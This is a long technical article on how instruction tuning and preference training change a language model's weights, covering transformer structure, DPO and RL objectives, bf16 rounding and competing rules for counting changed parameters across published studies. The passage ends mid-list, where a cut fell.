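# Which parameters change during instruction tuning and preference training, and what pretraining leaves in place

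## Base models, post-training and the difference between two sets of weights

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Developers usually train such a model in two phases. Pretraining fits the weights to a very large body of text, with next-token prediction as the only task, and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is all the later training meant to make the base model an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

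Pretraining and post-training adjust the same weights. Post-training normally adds no new parts to the network, so anyone who has a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before and another from after can subtract one from the other, number by number. Several developers now publish checkpoints from each stage, so outsiders can do this too. The result is a direct record of what post-training did to the network, but it is hard to interpret.

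### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose weights fall into a few groups. Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because researchers often use it and its close relatives to study post-training.

At every token position the network keeps a running vector, 4,096 numbers long in this model, which researchers call the residual stream. Each of the 32 layers computes two corrections from that vector, one by attention and one by a small feed-forward network (the MLP), and adds them on. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), lightly adapted:

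$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers, in which whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

The token embedding matrix holds one vector for each entry in the vocabulary and supplies the stream's starting value. Attention then moves information between positions. It does so through parallel units called heads, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

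$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_i=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{x_i W_Q\,(X_{\le i}W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, $X_{\le i}$ stacks the streams up to position $i$, and $d_h$ is the width of the head (128 here). The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, fix how heavily position $i$ draws on each position up to its own. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, fix what gets carried across. A change to $W_Q$ can therefore point a head at different words without altering what it copies from them, and a change to $W_V$ can do the reverse.

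The MLP works on each position separately. Most current models use the SwiGLU form, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced and which *Prox* (2026) still describes as the most widely adopted gated variant:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \big(xW_{\text{up}} \odot \text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}})\big)W_{\text{down}}$$

The up and gate matrices each expand the vector to 14,336 numbers. SiLU is a smooth function that pushes strongly negative values towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the gate scales the up values, and the down matrix brings the product back to 4,096 numbers. Before each attention and MLP block, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. After the last layer and one more normalisation, the output matrix (or unembedding matrix)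 converts the vector into a score for every vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the model's dimensions. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), whose largest model has the same layout, adds the exact vocabulary size (128,256) and keeps the embedding and output matrices separate. Multiplying out gives these counts:

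| Group | Contents | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | one matrix | 525 million | 6.5% |
| Attention | query, key, value and output matrices in 32 layers | 1,342 million | 16.7% |
| MLP | gate, up and down matrices in 32 layers | 5,637 million | 70.2% |
| Normalisation | two vectors per layer and a final one | 0.27 million | 0.003% |
| Output matrix | one matrix | 525 million | 6.5% |

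So the share of all parameters that changed mostly reflects how many weights changed in the MLP matrices. It would be almost the same whether all of the normalisation weights changed or none did.

### From base model to assistant

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) is an unusually complete example of post-training. The team trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models in three stages and released the data, the code and a checkpoint from each stage.

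Before any of that came pretraining, which minimises the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(t_{i+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_i)$ over the training text. Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities the model assigns. (The letter $\pi$ comes from "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions; a language model's actions are tokens.)

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, applies this same loss to prompts paired with good responses, normally counting only the response tokens. Lambert and colleagues used 939,344 prompts and went through them twice. People wrote some of the responses, and stronger models such as GPT-4o wrote many others. The SFT loss has no term that penalizes moving away from the base model, so if the weights stay near their starting values, it is because the run is short and the steps are small.

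Preference training works from comparisons. A judge, human or machine, sees two responses to a prompt $x$ and picks a winner $y_w$ over a loser $y_l$. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model $r$, a network that scores responses, so that the probability of $y_w$ beating $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function. They then train the language model to earn high reward without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the SFT checkpoint:

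$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

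The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2\approx 0.37$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes such a shift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted to, and without the penalty the trained model can end up producing only a few high-reward answers.

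KL divergence compares outputs, so it does not directly limit how far the weights move. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that connects to it, without changing the model's behaviour (setting aside some adjustments for normalisation). Almost every weight would then differ, but the KL divergence would be zero. As far as anyone has reported, training does not produce such rotations in practice, but the example shows that distance in behaviour and distance in weights are separate quantities.

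Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. The objective above has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The preference probability depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself, the DPO loss:

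$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad s_\theta(y)=\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $s_\theta(y)$ serves as the reward. It is positive when the model being trained gives response $y$ a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when that probability is lower.

Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The KL constraint enters implicitly through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, so the formula has no KL term.

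If preference training reached the exact solution, it would reweight the responses the SFT model already gives. A response that starts out ten times as likely as its rival stays more likely unless the rival's reward is higher by more than $\beta\ln 10$, which is 0.23 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A response with zero probability stays at zero. Real training only approximates this solution, and the formula describes only the model's behaviour, so it doesn't determine which weights change.

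Lambert and colleagues used a variant of DPO that normalises for response length. They also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them and adjusts the model. PPO reached average scores similar to or slightly lower than DPO's, and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took roughly 4 hours on one.

Their last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It uses the same KL-regularised objective as before, but a program replaces the reward model. The program gives a fixed reward (10 in their runs) if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or if the response obeys a checkable instruction such as a set number of paragraphs, and zero otherwise. The training set had only 29,946 prompts.

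The learning rate, which scales each update, also falls from stage to stage. It peaked at $3\times10^{-4}$ when Meta pretrained the 8B model. Lambert and colleagues then used $5\times10^{-6}$ for SFT, $5\times10^{-7}$ for DPO and $3\times10^{-7}$ for RLVR, which is a thousandth of the pretraining peak.

### Whose text the model trains on

The stages also differ in where the training text comes from. On-policy data is text that the current model has just produced. PPO trains only on this kind of data. It samples from the model, updates it, and samples again from the updated model. Off-policy data comes from another source, such as a person, another model or an older version of the same model. SFT on GPT-4o's answers is off-policy.

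DPO falls between the two, and papers label it inconsistently. Lambert and colleagues generated some of their preference pairs with their own SFT checkpoint, called those pairs on-policy, and found that including them improved the average result over using only pairs from other models. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, list the same Tülu 3 DPO run as not on-policy, since the pairs stay fixed while the model changes. Both usages are defensible. The disagreement doesn't affect their broader term, in-distribution data, which means text that closely matches what the current model would produce, regardless of its source. Mukherjee and colleagues also classify DPO as reinforcement learning, although DPO never samples from the model during training. Contrasts between "RL" and "SFT" in this field may therefore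 rest partly on DPO runs.

### Subtracting one checkpoint from another

For a single matrix, the weight difference is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}}$$

and the weight difference of a whole model is the collection of these over all its matrices. Differences add up along a chain, so that the step from base to DPO is the step from base to SFT plus the step from SFT to DPO. To express size, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, divide the Frobenius norm of the difference (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the norm of the earlier weights.

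The measured effect of post-training can depend on which earlier checkpoint is used for comparison. The Tülu 3 release contains the Llama 3.1 8B base model, then an SFT checkpoint, a DPO checkpoint and the final RLVR model. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the SFT and DPO checkpoints and found 81.4% of the weights unchanged, counting two stored values as equal if they differ by no more than $10^{-5}$. In the SFT stages they examined, only 6% to 15% of the weights were unchanged. Both comparisons are valid, but subtracting the base model from the DPO model captures both training steps and will most likely show changes in nearly all the weights, whereas subtracting the SFT model captures only the DPO step and shows changes in less than a fifth.

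The sizes of the weight changes follow a similar pattern. Qi and colleagues measured OLMo 2 7B, an open model with the same sequence of stages as Tülu 3, which they did not measure. The relative change was 0.073 from base to SFT and 0.002 from SFT to DPO. On those numbers, the difference between base and chat weights comes almost entirely from SFT, since the change from preference training was about a thirty-sixth as large.

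Small changes to the weights can noticeably change a model's behaviour. The DPO step left four fifths of Tülu 3 8B's weights unchanged, but between the SFT and DPO checkpoints the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.5 to 42.0. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares its answers with those of a fixed reference model, rose from 12.4% to 33.5%. Its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2.

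A claim about how much post-training changes a model's weights means little unless both checkpoints are specified. Tülu 3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were trained from the same base model, but neither was trained from the other, so the difference between their weights mixes the effects of two separate post-training runs. "Base versus RL" is also ambiguous because the difference may or may not include SFT. Some models, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

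Comparing the checkpoints shows how many weights changed, by how much, in which matrices and in which directions. Inferring what remains from pretraining is less direct. Every layer takes its input from a sum built by earlier layers, so a matrix that no stage of post-training changed may keep doing what pretraining fitted it to do, but it can also receive different inputs and affect the answer differently.

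## What counts as a changed parameter

Published figures for the share of weights that reinforcement learning changes range from zero to 98%. The training runs differ, but much of the spread comes from the rule each author uses to decide whether a weight has changed. The 98% figure is probably wrong, for reasons unrelated to that rule.

### The spacing of bf16 numbers

Developers normally publish open models in bf16, a 16-bit number format. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent (which power of two the number lies above) and seven hold the fraction. Seven bits give 128 combinations, so bf16 has only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. For a weight $w$ with $2^e\le|w|<2^{e+1}$, the gap between neighbouring values is

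$$2^{e-7}$$

This gap doubles at each power of two, so it is wider for large weights than for small ones. As a share of the weight, it is always between about 0.39% and 0.78%.

A weight near 0.02 lies between $2^{-6}$ and $2^{-5}$, where adjacent stored values are about $1.2\times10^{-4}$ apart. Suppose its stored value is 0.02002 and training adds $3\times10^{-5}$. The result, 0.02005, is closer to 0.02002 than to the next value up, 0.02014, so it rounds back to 0.02002 and a comparison of the two saved files shows no change. Near $10^{-4}$ the gap is only about $4.8\times10^{-7}$, so a change of $5\times10^{-6}$ covers about ten steps and shows up in the file.

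Training itself loses less than this suggests. Standard setups keep a second copy of the weights, called the master weights, in a 32-bit format (float32) and apply every update to that copy. Small changes add up there until they are large enough to change the bf16 value, which the model uses to compute. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured both copies during reinforcement learning on Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of Alibaba's open models. At a typical update, fewer than 1% of the bf16 values changed, while more than 99% of the master weights did. The number of weights that changed in a run can therefore differ greatly depending on which copy is compared, even before anyone picks a tolerance.

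### The rules in use

Update sparsity is the share of parameters that a given rule counts as unchanged:

$$\text{update sparsity}=1-\frac{\text{number of parameters counted as changed}}{\text{number of parameters}}$$

A sparse update doesn't make the model itself sparse. The unchanged weights keep their previous values, and the model still uses them.

The 81.4% figure for the DPO step of Tülu 3 8B depends on an absolute tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues count a weight as unchanged if $|w'-w|\le10^{-5}$, where $w$ and $w'$ are its values before and after the step. For weights larger than about 0.002, the gap between adjacent bf16 values is wider than $10^{-5}$, so every stored change is counted. Some changes to smaller weights are not. A weight that grows by 5%, from $1.00\times10^{-4}$ to $1.05\times10^{-4}$, counts as unchanged, and a weight of $4\times10^{-6}$ could even flip its sign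 and still count as unchanged.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replace the fixed tolerance with a relative one. A weight is unchanged if

$$|w'-w|\le 10^{-3}\max(|w|,|w'|)$$

A single bf16 step is at least 0.39% of the weight, about four times this tolerance, so two bf16 values count as equal under this rule only if every bit is the same.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the fixed tolerance can err in both directions. Their example of a false alarm is two weights, 1024.001 and 1024.002, which differ by more than $10^{-5}$ but round to the same bf16 number. This can only happen when the files store weights at higher precision than bf16. All the models that Mukherjee and colleagues measured are in bf16, so the fixed tolerance errs only by making their updates look sparser than they are.

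Two other rules use higher thresholds to ignore small changes. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) counts a weight as changed if its relative change is more than 1%. One bf16 step is always less than 1%, so a weight has to move by at least two steps. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) counts a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.01 of the standard deviation of its tensor (one named array of weights, such as a single layer's query matrix). This threshold is the same for every weight in the tensor, whatever the weight's size.

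The table gives the smallest stored change that each rule would count. The last row assumes a tensor with a standard deviation of 0.02.

| A weight counts as changed if it moves by | Weight near 0.02 | Weight near 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| more than $10^{-5}$ | 1 bf16 step | 21 bf16 steps |
| more than 0.1% (same as bitwise) | 1 bf16 step | 1 bf16 step |
| more than 1% | 2 bf16 steps | 3 bf16 steps |
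| more than 0.01 standard deviations | 2 bf16 steps | the weight has to roughly triple |

The rules differ by at most one step for the larger weight but by far more for the smaller one, so how much their results differ for a run depends on how many small weights the run changed.

The number of changed parameters also depends on the interval between the two checkpoints. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) compare bf16 values bit by bit between consecutive optimiser steps. They trained five models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters for 400 steps each. About 99% of the values stayed the same at a typical step, and above 98% did even at the steps where the most values changed.

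Even if each step of reinforcement learning changes only 1% of the weights, the whole run can change many more. If each of 400 steps changed a random 1% of the weights, chosen independently, only about 2% would be untouched at the end. Real runs change far fewer weights than that because many of the same weights change repeatedly, but the total still grows. In one run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed through 21 saved checkpoints, about 7% of the weights differed between one checkpoint and the next, and 23% differed between the start and the end.

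### What the counts show

Mukherjee and colleagues report that 68.5% to 96.0% of weights stayed unchanged in ten models after reinforcement learning or preference training. Their appendix repeats the count with smaller tolerances. The smallest tolerance, $10^{-8}$, is close to bitwise equality, because adjacent bf16 values are closer together than that only for weights below about two millionths in magnitude. In the table, GRPO and PRIME are reinforcement learning algorithms like PPO, and KTO and ORPO are preference-training methods related to DPO.

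| Model after training | Method | Unchanged within $10^{-5}$ | Unchanged within $10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral ORPO beta | ORPO | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Mistral ORPO alpha | ORPO | 53.2% | 50.4% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
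| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% | not given |

The effect of the tolerance varies a lot between models. It is negligible for DeepSeekMath, but for Eurus 7B the changed share rises from 4.0% under the looser tolerance to 28.2% under the tighter one, so most of the weights that changed in that run moved by less than $10^{-5}$. Eurus has the highest sparsity in the headline range, but its sparsity would be unremarkable under a near-bitwise count.

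The headline range also leaves out Mistral ORPO alpha, which appears only in the appendix. Its share of unchanged weights is 53.2%, well below the range's minimum of 68.5%. The main table has a smaller error. It gives 86.5% for a Llama 3 Instruct model trained with SimPO (another preference method), but the appendix lists that number for a different SimPO model and 76.4% for the Llama 3 Instruct one. At least half of the stored weights were still unchanged in all these runs, but I'd treat the paper's own summary of the changed share, "5% to 30% of parameters", as too low for a general rule.

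After SFT the picture reverses, with only 6% to 15% unchanged in Mukherjee and colleagues' three SFT checkpoints. Zhu and colleagues, with the bitwise rule and mostly newer models, found the same contrast:

| Starting model | Training | Unchanged (bitwise) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | SFT (DeepSeek-R1-Distill) | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | RL, five separate runs | 36.3% to 53.8% |
| Qwen3 8B base | SFT (Klear-Reasoner) | 0.6% |
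| Klear-Reasoner 8B after SFT | RL | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 8B base | RL, two separate runs | 79.7% and 79.9% |
| Qwen3 14B base | SFT (UniReason) | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 14B base | RL (UniReason) | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RL | 91.7% |

Across their full set of models, Zhu and colleagues report that 36% to 92% of parameters are unchanged after RL, and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. The 36% comes from a 1.5B model trained for more than 3,000 steps. Mukherjee and colleagues' data show a range of 50% to 88% in the near-bitwise column of the earlier table, so the two papers disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

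The UniReason pair is the most useful comparison because both runs started from the same base model and reached similar scores on mathematics. SFT changed 81% of the stored weights and RL changed 32%. The evidence is thinner for SFT than for RL, with only three SFT checkpoints in each paper. The training method alone also doesn't determine how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues found one SFT run that changed 8.8% of the weights and one DPO run that changed 92.3%.

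Using the 1% rule, Runwal and colleagues report that RL changes about 5% of weights. They report that mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and RL that uses about 27 billion tokens of selected text, changed more than 90%. The 5% isn't comparable with the 32% for UniReason, because the 1% rule ignores every weight that moved by a single bf16 step.

### Two results that don't fit

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, report that every method they compared changed about 98% of Qwen3 14B's parameters (97.83% and 97.80% for two SFT models, 97.81% for an RL model). They conclude that updates are "pervasive, not sparse" and that SFT and RL models behave differently because of the training objective rather than the extent of the change.

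These appear to be the same released UniReason checkpoints in which Zhu and colleagues count 32% of weights as changed after RL. If the files are in bf16, a different tolerance can't explain the gap, because no tolerance gives a higher count than a bitwise comparison. Files in float32 could explain it, since nearly every weight would then differ in some late digit. But float32 wouldn't explain why the total change Bai and colleagues report for the RL model is within about 1% of the totals for the SFT models, although the learning rate they list for SFT is fifty times the one for RL. The share of changed normalisation weights is 55.23% in all three models.

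The numbers may be this similar because the comparison used a model other than the one all three started from, so that one large shared difference outweighed the rest, but this is a guess. The paper also makes an arithmetic error, giving the number of changed parameters as 1.44 billion, which is about a tenth of the model, not 98%. Until someone reproduces the result, it is weak evidence that RL changes nearly all weights.

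At the other extreme, Verma finds that no weight moves by more than 0.01 standard deviations. This holds for a 14B model after 200 steps of RL on all its weights, and for a 32B model after 100 steps with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices. Verma concludes that RL produces "a diffuse field of tiny shifts" and no separate subnetwork of updated weights.

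Verma prints the norm of the 14B model's weight difference, relative to the original weights, as 0.001010%, but the percent sign is almost certainly a mistake. The same table gives 0.001063 for the MLP weights and 0.001140 for the attention weights, without a percent sign. Those two groups contain most of the model's weights, so the figure for the whole model should be close to theirs. The relative change is therefore about 0.001, or 0.1%, which is half the size of the DPO step in OLMo 2 7B and ordinary for this kind of training.

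A relative change of 0.001 means that a typical weight moved by roughly 0.001 standard deviations (assuming the weights average about zero). Verma's threshold is ten times higher, so it's unsurprising that hardly any weights exceed it. This result doesn't contradict a count that uses a threshold of $10^{-5}$. It also doesn't show that the change is diffuse, because the small changes below Verma's threshold could be spread over all the weights or confined to a fifth of them.

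For a weight more than about 2.6 standard deviations from zero, a single bf16 step is larger than 0.01 standard deviations. So if the count is exactly zero and the saved weights are in bf16, none of those large weights changed at all. But the table shows 0.00%, which is rounded to two decimals, so the true count could be as high as 740,000 of the model's 14.8 billion weights.

### Measuring distance instead of counting

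Counts ignore how far each weight moved. The relative norm, the measure behind the OLMo 2 7B figures, takes that into account:

$$\epsilon=\frac{\|W'-W\|_F}{\|W\|_F}$$

Here $W$ and $W'$ are the earlier and later matrix, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. No tolerance is involved, and changes too small to matter add almost nothing to the total. Cosine similarity instead treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists:

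$$\cos(W,W')=\frac{\langle W,W'\rangle}{\|W\|_F\,\|W'\|_F}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If training multiplied every weight by 1.1, the cosine would still be 1, but the relative norm would be 0.1.

A cosine near 1 can make a change look smaller than it is. When the two matrices have the same norm, $\epsilon^2=2(1-\cos)$, so a cosine of 0.999 corresponds to a relative change of 4.5%, and a cosine of 0.99 to one of 14%, which is large for post-training.

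Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, applied both measures to eight pairs of base and instruct models. Almost every tensor changed. In Llama 3.1 8B none of the 291 tensors was identical in the two versions, and in Qwen2.5 7B only two of 339 were, both of them small. Counting tensors is the bluntest way to count changes, because one altered entry among millions is enough. The cosine was still about 0.99 or higher in every pair. For Mistral 7B v0.3, it is fair to say both that every tensor changed and that the weights barely moved, since the mean relative norm was 0.006. The mean was 0.015 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.045 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.156 for Llama 3.2 1B.

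Wang's averages give each tensor in a layer equal weight, so a normalisation vector with a few thousand entries counts as much as an MLP matrix with tens of millions. A norm over all the weights together can give a different result. Some authors divide by the sum of both norms instead of the earlier norm alone, which roughly halves the ratio. Wang seems to mix the two versions in places. For Qwen models with further pretraining on code or mathematics, one row pairs a cosine of 0.70 with a ratio of 0.36, and another pairs 0.64 with 0.83. These pairs fit the formulas only if the first row uses the halved version. The cosines, between 0.53 and 0.75, still show that further pretraining changed the weights much more than post-training did.

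Both measures compare weights position by position, so they depend on the order in which a network stores its units. Wang shuffled the hidden units of one MLP in Qwen2.5 1.5B, rearranging all three matrices to match. The MLP's output stayed the same up to rounding error, but the cosine between its weights and the instruct version's fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. A low cosine therefore wouldn't prove that the network computes something different, although a high one does show that post-training left the units in place.

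### Choosing a test

Bitwise comparison is the right test for whether post-training left a stored number exactly as it was. Miahi and Belilovsky apply it to single optimiser steps because it also gives the amount of data a training cluster has to send to keep its copies of the model in sync. It can't show that training never updated a weight, because that requires the float32 master weights, which developers rarely publish.

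A threshold such as 1% or 0.01 standard deviations is suited to testing whether any individual weight moved a lot. The result depends on the threshold chosen, so a table with several thresholds, like the one in the appendix of Mukherjee and colleagues, is much more informative than a single one. The relative norm is a better measure of how far a whole matrix moved, and reporting the cosine with it helps separate a change of scale from a change of direction.

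None of these tests measures a change in behaviour. Runwal and colleagues found that RL changed about the same share of weights with or without mid-training beforehand, but RL was far more effective on the mid-trained models. Measuring behaviour requires comparing outputs. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of a base model and its RL-trained versions on the same text. The difference was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one RL model and more than 98% for another. This result is also called "sparse", but the term here refers to positions in a text, and the result could be the same whether training had changed 5% of the model's weights or all of them.

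## Why reward and preference training change fewer stored weights than supervised training

SFT usually leaves less than a fifth of the stored weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning and preference training usually leave more than half unchanged. Researchers have proposed four explanations: the training data, the terms that keep a model near its starting point, the length of the run, and rounding, which hides small updates. Rounding accounts for most of the unchanged weights, but it can't explain the difference between the methods on its own, because developers store SFT checkpoints in bf16 too.

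### Familiar training data

Mukherjee and colleagues favour in-distribution data as the main cause. They argue that a model needs little change to learn from responses to which it already gives high probability. Reinforcement learning usually has such data and SFT usually doesn't, so an ordinary comparison mixes up the method with the data. To separate them, the paper pairs SFT with familiar data and DPO with unfamiliar data:

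| Model | Training | Data | Unchanged within $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | SFT on the model's own filtered answers | in-distribution | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | RAFT++ (repeated rounds of sampling, filtering and SFT) | in-distribution | 69.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO after SFT | in-distribution | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | out-of-distribution | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | out-of-distribution | 6.8% |
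| Zephyr 7B beta | DPO | out-of-distribution | 7.7% |

The DPO figures for unfamiliar data are less reliable than they look. The paper's table lists 7.7% for Zephyr and 6.8% for the Llama model, but its text lists 6.8% for Zephyr. The Llama row is also doubtful because its figure is identical to the one for SFT and its label names an SFT checkpoint, although the test was meant to skip SFT. The evidence for dense DPO updates may therefore come from only one model.

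Even so, the table shows that the training method alone doesn't determine how many weights change. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the paper combines its own runs with public checkpoints that also have different learning rates and training lengths. The two Qwen runs differ by 22 percentage points, although both used in-distribution data.

### KL penalties, clipping and training length

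The KL penalty is an obvious possible cause, so Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with GRPO both with and without it. The share of unchanged weights was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it, a difference too small to mean much between single runs. Similarly, when Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, 79.7% of the weights kept exactly the same bits.

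Mukherjee and colleagues also dismiss gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a limit, as an explanation. They report similar sparsity with and without it, but they label the two figures only by whether the run had a KL penalty, so the evidence on clipping is weaker.

Training length matters more. In their run with PRIME, the share of unchanged weights fell at first and then levelled off near 80%. They point out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for over 8,000 steps, more than 20 times as long, and 86% of its weights still didn't change. But R1-Zero is about a hundred times larger, and they also find that larger models in a family tend to change a smaller share of their weights.

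The plateau doesn't seem to be general. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that sparsity falls gradually as reinforcement learning continues. Zhu and colleagues' five runs from one 1.5B model fit this pattern. The two from the long-running ProRL project left 38% and 36% of the weights unchanged, while the other three left 46% to 54%. The runs also differed in data and algorithms, so training length may not explain the whole gap.

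### Small steps and bf16 rounding

The gradient measures how steeply, and in which direction, the loss changes as each weight changes. In Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs, about 99% of the gradient entries were non-zero at each step, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same. Zero gradients therefore don't explain why most weights didn't change in these runs.

The explanation depends on Adam, the optimiser that developers use for nearly all language models. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a slower running average $v$ of their squares. It then takes the step

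$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the hats mark a correction for the start of training, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays the same, the fraction is close to 1 or −1, and the step is about $\eta$ whether the gradient is large or small. This also suggests why gradient clipping has little effect, since shrinking all the gradients by the same factor changes the numerator and the denominator equally.

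Miahi and Belilovsky prove an upper limit on the step:

$$|\Delta w|\le\eta\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_2}}$$

Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly old values fade from the two averages. The formula leaves out weight decay, an optional term that shrinks the weights. With the common defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, the limit is $10\eta$. With 0.9 and 0.95, which many language model developers use, it is about $1.4\eta$. Steps near the higher limit are unlikely in practice. Even an artificial sequence of 100,000 almost-zero gradients followed by a burst of large ones produced a step of only $6.6\eta$.

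At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, a typical step is therefore at most about $3\times10^{-6}$. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about $1.2\times10^{-4}$ apart, so the stored value changes only after the weight has moved more than half that distance, or $6.1\times10^{-5}$. This takes about 20 steps of this size in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky use $|w|/256$ as a rule of thumb for the threshold, which would give 26 steps. The exact half-spacing is always between $|w|/512$ and $|w|/256$.

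Those 20 steps add up only because the training software keeps a float32 master copy of the weight. If it applied updates directly to the bf16 weight, the weight would round back to 0.02 after each step and never change. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measured these lost updates during DPO on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and found that direct bf16 updates need larger learning rates to compensate.

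Most weights are large enough for rounding to hide a single step. By the rule of thumb, the cutoff at this learning rate is about $7.7\times10^{-4}$. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined are above it, which is slightly less than the 99% they observed to be unchanged. They attribute the difference partly to gradients that keep changing sign, which makes $m$ small.

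Two kinds of experiment support this account:

- **Changing the number format.** *SparseRL-Sync* compared formats in one GRPO run on a 30B model. Nearly all the float32 master weights changed between synchronisations, but the share was 2.4% in FP16, which has three more fraction bits than bf16, 0.6% in bf16, and 0.07% in the coarser FP8.
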